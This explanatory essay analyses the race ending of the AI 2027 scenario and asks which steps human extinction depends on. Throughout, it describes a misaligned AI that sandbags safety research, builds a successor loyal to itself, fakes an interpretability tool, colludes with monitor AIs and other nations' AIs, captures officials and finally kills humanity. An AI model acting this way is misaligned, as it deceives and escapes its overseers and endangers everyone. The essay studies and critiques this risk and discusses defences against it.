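# How superintelligence leads to human extinction in the AI 2027 race ending

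## The AI 2027 scenario and how its race ending unfolds

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the rest of this decade. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In December 2027, this produces a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of company executives and government officials keeps control of the technology. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them, and in mid-2030 a descendant of that AI kills humanity. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the lead author, say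 that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

About a dozen events occur between the AI coming under suspicion and the deaths, and it is far from obvious how many of them extinction depends on. A reader can find the swarms of poisonous insect-sized drones silly without finding a flaw in the argument for extinction. The early events, even if convincing, do not by themselves give a reason to believe the last one.

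### Who wrote it, and how

Four people worked out the content of AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former governance researcher at OpenAI who published a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard, specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him with "the fun parts". A vivid detail in the story may therefore be storytelling rather than part of the forecast.

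Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. According to the print edition, they did this "many times" before they had a version they found plausible. They also took feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and AI engineering, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises.

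In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of advanced AI. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project says it starts there because this is the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The entire race ending takes place after that date. Most sessions end with someone building superintelligence, which doesn't always follow human intentions. In some sessions China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. Players can come up with moves that a single writer would miss, but they can't supply data on how a superintelligence behaves.

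AI 2027 says its writers were not aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They later added the slowdown ending, from the same starting point, to also show how things might go better.

Calling the scenario "most plausible" is a weaker claim than saying it will probably happen. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode on AI risk, Lifland explained that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue over. The team wanted the most plausible story it could write at its chosen level of detail.

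### Where the ending starts

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than those its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain had set out the intended goals and rules in a document called the "Spec" and trained the model to follow it, but the training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Evaluators could check the model's honesty only in a narrow range of cases, such as well-defined machine-learning problems. In all other cases, an answer that only looked honest scored as well as an honest one. This training left Agent-4 with drives to keep doing research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It has almost no concern for what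 humans want, which AI 2027 compares to most people's concern for the preferences of insects. The plot depends only on how Agent-4 behaves, so readers who object to describing an AI in such terms can, as a footnote suggests, read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

OpenBrain's researchers have grounds for suspicion but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some safety research improves, as if it had been spending effort on doing that work badly. Probes, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity, keep flagging deception and AI takeover, but they also give false alarms. Nobody can check by reading Agent-4's reasoning, because it thinks in long strings of numbers instead of English. AI 2027 acknowledges that much depends on this last assumption. If the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful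 English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor, Agent-3. The argument against this is that DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese AI company, is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 the other way, so switching two votes would change the ending. OpenBrain then applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

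Agent-4's main task is now to research its successor, Agent-5, and it builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. It does most of this work openly, because research on aligning an AI to one set of goals looks much like research on aligning it to another. Agent-4's own goals are a jumble, and it doesn't try to sort them out. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by accumulating power and resources and removing threats. Neither system has killing people as a goal, so if everyone dies, the later steps of the story have to show that killing them was useful or that their survival got in the way.

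Many people reject the premise that OpenBrain builds a misaligned Agent-5 and keeps using it, and AI 2027 itself says that the literature contains no consensus about what goals such AIs would have. But someone can accept the premise and still doubt that everyone dies.

### The race ending, date by date

- November 2027: OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company, and the Oversight Committee gives it more autonomy.
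- November 2027: China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and the US President turns them down.
- December 2027: Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress begin to consult Agent-5 directly, in what the authors call probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.
- Early 2028: DeepCent's misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, reaches an agreement with Agent-5 to support each other's interests against the humans.
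- Mid-2028: Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and OpenBrain releases it to the public.
- 2028: Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.
- 2028: Both countries open special economic zones, where ordinary regulation does not apply and an AI plans all production.
- End of 2028: Factories in the zones are turning out a million new robots a month.
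- 2029: The United States and China agree to stop their arms build-up and to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it.
- Late 2029: New zones open all over the world, and most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of a job.
- Early 2030: Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live.
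- Mid-2030: Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

### How firmly the authors hold to it

Just before splitting into two endings, AI 2027 warns that what follows is guesswork about the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, and compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. A beginner can be confident that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. Whether the same confidence is justified here depends on how closely taking over the world resembles chess, where both sides start with equal forces and skill almost entirely decides the result. Agent-5 starts with no army or factories, and humans could still switch it off. Much of the race ending describes how it overcomes these disadvantages.

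AI 2027 describes a specific path because its authors think much of the exercise's value would have been lost if they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win. They say they are "not particularly attached" to this path, explored many other branches while writing, and would like readers to write their own. The project has offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They are also less confident about later dates. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research, they thought progress from roughly matching an OpenBrain engineer to surpassing all humans at everything could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario shows.

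Their dates have moved several times since. In November 2025 they added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings". When they published, 2027 was their modal (most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were somewhat later. A forecast that allows for long delays has its median after its most likely year.

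In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. Meanwhile, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder is the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only a slight further shortening of timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

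The big change came on 10 November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) puts this AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the update, all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, an AI will also beat top experts at virtually every other task. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

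Not everyone agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's measurements of how fast AI is taking over AI research are no evidence that the resulting system will master everything else. Mastering other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect quickly. This objection applies directly to the race ending, because Agent-5 has to be good at politics, weapons and factories as well as machine learning.

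Between these updates, in July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo does not expect this to happen, and the group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said that under current conditions AIs were more likely than not to turn on people. So Kokotajlo is not committed to the details of the race ending, but he believes fairly strongly in the danger it describes.

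Most of these date changes matter little to how the extinction happens. If the story started in 2031 instead of 2027, Agent-5 would still have to win over the same sorts of officials and get hold of the same sorts of factories. The gaps between events can matter more, because the committee is under more pressure when a rival is two months behind than when it is five years behind.

### Testing a step by removing it

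Simple arithmetic illustrates the trade-off Lifland described. Suppose a story has twelve steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance that all twelve happen is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. If the ending depends on only four of them, and those four keep the same odds without the rest, the chance of the ending is at least 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reader who multiplies together the odds of every detail in the race ending could greatly underestimate the chance of extinction. Identifying the steps that extinction depends on helps avoid this error.

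The way to find them is to remove a step, leave the rest of the story as intact as possible, and ask whether extinction still follows. There are three possible results:

- A necessary step is one without which extinction no longer follows.
- A replaceable step does a job that the argument needs, but some other event could do the same job.
- An illustrative detail does no such job, and deleting it changes nothing about the outcome.

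A successful objection to a necessary step defeats the argument. An objection to a replaceable step achieves less, because the objector must also show that the substitutes fail. An objection to an illustrative detail does not affect the conclusion, even if it is correct.

AI 2027 mentions that in 2029, shortly before the end, the Dow Jones index of American share prices has just passed one million. This is an illustrative detail that doesn't affect the outcome. Without it, Consensus-1 would still have its robots, its factories and the trust of both governments, and people would still die in mid-2030. Wealth may help to prevent resistance by keeping the public content, but that effect would come from general prosperity, which the scenario also establishes with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty.

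As the reply suggests, the result can depend on how broadly one describes a step. The 6–4 tally of the committee's vote, for example, is an illustrative detail, since 7–3 would have served just as well. The decision to keep using Agent-4 is more than that, because in the slowdown ending the committee decides the other way, OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down, and humans stay in control. The result also depends on the outcome in question, since an event may be enough to give AIs control of the world without causing human extinction.

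The AI Futures Project's own short summary of the race ending suggests which parts the group considers central. It keeps the rapid deployment of the AI, the AI's capture of the US government (officials keep their formal powers but use them as the AI wants), the robot build-up and the biological weapon. It unsurprisingly omits the Dow Jones, but it also omits the 2029 deal with China and Consensus-1, the system that does the killing in the full story.

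## How Agent-5 makes officials depend on it

When OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027, the AI can outthink everyone in the company, but humans can still take away the chips it runs on. In the race ending they never do, because Agent-5 becomes so useful, first to its overseers and then to the government, that hardly anyone who could stop it wants to.

### Controlling the evidence

Even before Agent-5 exists, OpenBrain's managers in AI 2027 are in the habit of asking an AI what to do. From June 2027 they consult Agent-3 on allocating resources and handling the government. They are sceptical at first, but defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. It helps less with decisions whose effects are hard to measure, because on those it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

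Agent-5 starts by studying the company's Slack messages, emails and other internal data to learn what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop, and what evidence would make the committee trust it more. It then prevents the first kind from appearing and produces plenty of the second. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a fake interpretability tool, a program that is supposed to show researchers what is going on inside a model. Researchers test the tool on cases where they already know the answer, and it gets every one right. When they use it on Agent-5, it falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Because the tool has passed every test, anyone who still suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

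OpenBrain also has its older AIs monitor Agent-5. But Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-3 costs more to run than Agent-5, so most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is far less capable. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. People can read all of the real code, but they can't understand it. Agent-5 doesn't show them faked code, because they might notice.

The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy over power plants, commercial products, lobbying and defence research. It needs little convincing, because China is only a few months behind and nothing bad has happened since the committee decided that things were probably fine.

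An AI that is smarter than its overseers gains this much control over what they see only if they also let it build the tools they use to examine it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether anyone should believe AIs that invent a lie detector for AIs, test it themselves, and say it works. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain avoids this problem by locking the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share and asking isolated older copies the same questions, which catches them telling contradictory lies. Weaker AIs search the copies' messages for more lies, which researchers use to train their own detector. Agent-5 would be much harder to catch than Agent-4, so the overseers' best chance of getting independent evidence comes before they deploy it.

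### Becoming indispensable

From December 2027, senior officials consult Agent-5 through a charismatic video avatar. Almost all of those with access use it for hours every day. It explains complicated issues better than any human on their staff and finds better ways to achieve the officials' goals. AI 2027 compares being cut off from it to losing your laptop and your best friend at once.

Agent-5 advises so many officials that it can also broker deals between them. It has already talked to them, so it doesn't have to guess what they would accept, as an ordinary lobbyist would. It can tell a Cabinet secretary that a senator cares about a certain project, and that supporting it might win her over to the secretary's agenda. Both officials gain, and Agent-5 chooses which deals to suggest. Officials who handle secrets get separate copies on secure machines, but Agent-5 has built in ways for those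 copies to leak anything important to the rest. Within a few months, it knows about everything significant happening in the US government.

Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. Other people call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who do use it outcompete them. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

### Dependence, influence, capture and formal control

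"Almost always accept" could describe several different relationships. Suppose a Cabinet secretary has to decide whether to pay for outside inspectors at OpenBrain's datacentres.

- Dependence: she can't do the work without Agent-5. It drafts the options and estimates the costs, because her department no longer has analysts who could. She may still choose freely, and the advice may be perfectly honest.
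- Influence: Agent-5 changes what she decides. She planned to hire a hundred inspectors, reads a briefing that dwells on the delays they would cause, and hires twenty.
- Capture: she still has the power to decide, but she uses it as Agent-5 wants. She cancels the inspectors because Agent-5 is against them, and would have signed just as readily if it had been in favour.
- Formal control: the law gives the decision to Agent-5, and nobody asks her.

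The AI Futures Project uses "capture" by analogy with a company that gets its regulator to serve its interests. Capture is hard to see from outside because it depends on what the official would have done if the AI had wanted something else. An official who accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations may be captured or may have an excellent adviser. Formal control would be easy to see, but the AIs never need it outside the special economic zones. Even in 2030, Consensus-1 asks for permission to expand into areas where people live, and gets it.

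### Why the advice has to be good

Agent-5 gives accurate advice whenever someone can check it, because officials would soon stop using an adviser that was often wrong. It distorts its advice only where nobody can check. An official would find out within days if Agent-5 misjudged a vote in Congress, but if it tells her that China would cheat on a treaty, and so nobody signs the treaty, she never finds out whether that was true. Whether Agent-5 itself is safe is even harder to check, since a clear answer may come only when it is too late to act on it.

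A good track record doesn't solve this. Suppose an official at first sees a 60% chance that her AI adviser is unreliable and right only half the time, a 30% chance that it is competent and honest, and a 10% chance that it is competent but lies when it can't be caught. Its next ten checkable recommendations are all right. An unreliable adviser would manage that about once in a thousand tries, so she can practically rule it out. The chance that the adviser is competent and honest rises to 75%, but the chance that it lies when it can't be caught also rises, from 10% to 25%.

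The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. An honest adviser and a careful liar would produce the same record, so the odds between them stay at three to one no matter how often she checks. She learns that her adviser is competent, but not whose side it is on. OpenBrain had the same problem when it tried to train Agent-4 to be honest.

### How far people defer to AI advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested something close to this situation. In one of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then got advice on five of those questions, either in a conversation with an AI or as a one-line hint. For some students the AI argued for the right answer on each of the first four questions, and for others it was wrong on all four. The fifth was the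 question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it.

Among students who had conversations with the AI and learned the correct answer after each question, the AI with a perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. So feedback helped students resist an AI that had always been wrong, but did not help them resist one that had been right on every earlier question.

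In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. After a perfect record, GPT-5 persuaded people over 90% of the time, against 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, a perfect record made no clear difference (51% against 45%). People tended to rely on the AI from the start and to rely on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. Even then, they were bad at working out why it was wrong. In the first experiment, students rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the AI to mislead them. An official who catches Agent-5 giving bad advice might well assume it made an honest mistake.

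These were mostly students answering puzzles in conversations of five minutes or less, with nothing at stake and no colleagues to ask. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that did put some money at stake. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the researchers chose because their AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

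Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one helped a little. People asked the AI less often, and the share of correct answers among those with access rose to 17%, but they still almost never declined to answer. For an oversight committee, "we don't know whether this system is safe" may be the most important answer, and it is the kind people rarely gave once they had AI advice. A committee has far more than ten cents at stake and might be far more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

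However, people can trust an AI adviser more than a human one without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations didn't change. One possible explanation is that donations depend mostly on values, which people feel able to judge for themselves, while the puzzles depended on facts. If so, Agent-5 would do better to supply an official's facts than to tell her what to want, which is roughly what it does in the story.

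AI assistants don't do much to discourage deference either. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well they support human agency, including whether they leave important decisions to the user. On that last measure, the average score was 39%, with Anthropic's models at about 60% and xAI's at 18%. Typically an assistant expressed some hesitation about making the decision but still recommended a course of action.

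### What governments were doing by late 2026

According to preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments report using AI. Rey (2026) writes in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that this use has outpaced the rules, and that members and staff also use unapproved tools. According to Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), as many as 15% of speeches in the British and Swedish parliaments contained passages written by AI, and no politician had told voters.

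Some institutions limit how their staff use AI. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from parliament or the media (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). US Senate staff may use three chat tools for official work, but Senate policy prohibits AI systems that can access internal drives, email or Teams chats on their own (Chen, 2026, *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*). A rule like the Senate's at OpenBrain would have hindered Agent-5's first move.

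Most of this is help with writing and research, which is far less reliance than AI 2027 describes. In the scenario, about six months after officials first gain access to Agent-5, the government almost always does what it recommends.

### Would officials really go along with it?

Six months is extremely fast for a bureaucracy. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* argues that the scenario underestimates the obstacles to putting AI to use, noting that most industrial revolutions raised productivity by only 0.5–1% a year. The reviewer expects AI to raise it faster, but not as fast as AI 2027 assumes.

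In AI 2027, officials come to depend on Agent-5 because they compete with each other. A senator who wants better advice than her opponent can use Agent-5 without waiting for the whole civil service to modernise, and Agent-5 needs only the people at the top to depend on it. There are already small signs of this pressure. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) reported in April 2026 that some Democrats were pushing their party to use AI-generated content in its messaging because the party had been slow to adapt to social media trends.

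But competition also gives politicians a reason to expose each other's use of AI. In November 2026, the Mail on Sunday published photographs concerning a speech by the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft but that nobody had used the suggestions. As long as relying on AI is embarrassing, attacking a rival for it may work better than copying them. This might change once AI advice brings results voters can see, such as a booming economy. It seems less likely to change for judges or auditors, who don't keep their jobs by outperforming a rival.

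Officials could also ask more than one AI. The European Parliament is building a platform that gives its members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). A member could put the same question to all four and investigate when the answers differ. This doesn't help in the race ending, because the other American AIs are well behind Agent-5. DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal with it.

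A weaker AI can still help check a stronger one. OpenBrain's older models flag some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious, so part of the problem is that the company ignores the warnings. In the slowdown ending, all members of the Oversight Committee, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, except consumers' private ones. The rule is meant to stop members from plotting against each other, but it would also make it much harder for an AI to trade favours between them in secret.

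Each time an official follows Agent-5's advice, it gains more autonomy, computing power or, later, factories, and she may not be able to take these back if she changes her mind. One could object that Agent-5 only advises, so officials can still refuse. AI 2027 accepts this up to a point, since Agent-5 decides against an open coup in December 2027 because humans could probably still shut it down.

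The Inference Magazine reviewer finds the scenario less frightening because its bad outcome depends on leaders behaving irresponsibly, and would worry more if everyone acted defensibly and things still went wrong. This is a fair criticism of November 2027, when a "jubilant" committee gives more power to Agent-5 even though OpenBrain's own researchers had warned about the AI that built it. The criticism is less convincing for the months that follow, because an official who takes the best advice she can get, checks it where possible and finds that it holds up is acting defensibly.

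### Do officials have to be captured?

Even if officials keep making up their own minds, Agent-5 still needs them to leave it running and not investigate it too closely. It also needs their approval for things like more autonomy and exemptions from regulation.

Officials can fail to act for many reasons other than capture. They may not know there is a problem, disagree about how serious it is, worry about losing to China, or take too long. For example, the committee voted to keep using Agent-4 before Agent-5 existed to advise anyone.

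Agent-5 would find it harder to get approvals without capturing officials, because an official has to sign them. But officials may have their own reasons to sign. Alexander predicts that governments would support rapid automation mainly because a country that held back would soon fall far behind its rivals, and treats the AIs' political skill as an additional reason.

Capture is therefore only one way to meet the condition this route to extinction depends on, which is that nobody intervenes effectively while intervention can still work. Even officials who had followed Agent-5's advice for months could close off this route by shutting it down in time. This weakens the objection about slow bureaucracies. Their slowness protects people only when Agent-5 needs official approval, and a government that takes years to adopt Agent-5 might also take years to decide to stop it.

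## How much persuasive power the story needs

It is natural to assume that an AI could win over a government only if it could talk anyone into anything. The AI Futures Project says that its story needs much less. Three levels of ability are worth keeping apart:

- Ordinary lobbying: doing what a competent human lobbyist does, such as learning what officials want, giving them useful information and offering them deals.
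- Superhuman lobbying: doing the same things better than any human.
- Superpersuasion: being able to convince anyone of anything, for example getting a loyal officer to betray her country by showing her some text on a screen.

The AI Futures Project doesn't rule out superpersuasion, but left it out of the story because it isn't sure that even a superintelligence could superpersuade a typical person. Agent-5 is a superhuman lobbyist in the story, but the group says the plot would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist.

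This claim is narrower than it sounds, because it is only about Agent-5 having less skill with people. Agent-5 still gives superior advice, works fast and controls the evidence its overseers see. Many important people already trust it, and they have voters, job losses and China to worry about.

### Testing the claim scene by scene

Humans persuade the Oversight Committee to keep using Agent-4. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that adds safety training and monitoring but lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. A month later, Agent-5 asks the same committee for more autonomy and supports the request with impressive prototypes. The members need little convincing by then, so an ordinary lobbyist who controlled the safety evidence could probably have persuaded them.

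The President's refusal of China's proposed pause requires even less persuasion from the AI. Most of the American public wants talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he nods. Readers may doubt that a president would agree so easily, which would be a reason to question the story's view of politicians rather than its view of AI's persuasive power.

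The military is harder to win over, because senior officers have to believe Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons and also accept taking humans out of some decisions. Similar warnings from humans have worked before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But the armed forces have their own spies and satellites, and an ordinary lobbyist might fail if these found no evidence. In the story they would soon find some, because the Chinese AIs are urging Beijing to build up its forces too.

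The scenes with the public fit the claim least well. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. A year later, people are happy to let AI replace them at work, and even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5. No typical lobbyist could achieve that by talking. However, most of the change comes from the government's generous financial support for people who lose their jobs. By 2029 people also trust the AI because week after week passes without any treachery. The story doesn't need the sceptics to soften, because by then the public is already laughing at them for predicting disasters that never came.

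So the claim mostly holds, as long as Agent-5 keeps its other advantages.

### How persuasive AI already is

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

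Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Changes made after the main training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Combining everything that worked would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start.

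The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, but the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

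These experiments compared AIs with each other, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with humans. The AIs were more persuasive than every group, including people who persuade for a living and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters lost even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

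| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance.

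The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI 2027 similarly describes Agent-5 as able to produce arguments and evidence for its side with superhuman speed.

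Talking helps Agent-5 only if someone then signs something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 12.8 points more likely in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The Oversight Committee is in a similar position, because its members already want to beat China and Agent-5 only has to get them to act on it.

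These results show current AI outperforming skilled humans in short text conversations, but falling far short of superpersuasion. In the comparison with humans, fewer than half (48%) of the people who at first opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. The effects also faded. In the earlier *Science* study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

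### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of these participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, while officials in AI 2027 talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It matters less that an effect fades within months if people have another conversation the next day. Repeated contact can also change people in ways that one conversation doesn't. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users. Belief that AI is really conscious rose by about 5 percentage points after a month of repeated use but barely changed after a single session. This is weak evidence about politics, but it suggests that short experiments miss some effects of repeated contact.

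Officials would also talk to Agent-5 through a video avatar. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when nobody had told it to persuade, so the effect isn't limited to text.

The stakes were low as well. People risk little by signing a petition, and in the comparison with canvassers they could give at most £1 to charity. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial with 6,474 people in which more than 60% followed a chatbot's high-stakes advice about their own lives. A general deciding whether to let an AI control weapons has more to lose than the people in that trial, and longer to think.

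The most important omission from the experiments is probably opposition. Nobody argued the other side, and participants had no staff to check the AI's claims. A Cabinet secretary has analysts, rivals and journalists looking for mistakes, so an adviser who made many claims and got a third of them wrong could quickly ruin their reputation. Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough protection, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and still 5.4 points among better informed ones.

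The experiments could therefore overstate or understate what Agent-5 could do, because long relationships should make it more persuasive while organised opponents should reduce its influence. In the story, the opponents' staff also use Agent-5, which removes much of the protection they would normally provide.

### Buterin's proposal: an AI on your side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people could defend themselves against superintelligent persuasion. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he proposes giving individuals an AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. They would then have help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. An early example he gives is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. He also wants people to get information from a wider range of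 sources, so that no single AI can control what everyone sees.

Buterin accepts that it would be very difficult to give such an AI to everyone in the few years the scenario allows. But if a small number of people make the important decisions, it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and programmers first. Many of the people he knows in these groups already consult several AIs.

He mainly targets superpersuasion, which AI 2027 doesn't use. The proposal still matters, because a loyal analyst could also help an official deal with an ordinary lobbyist.

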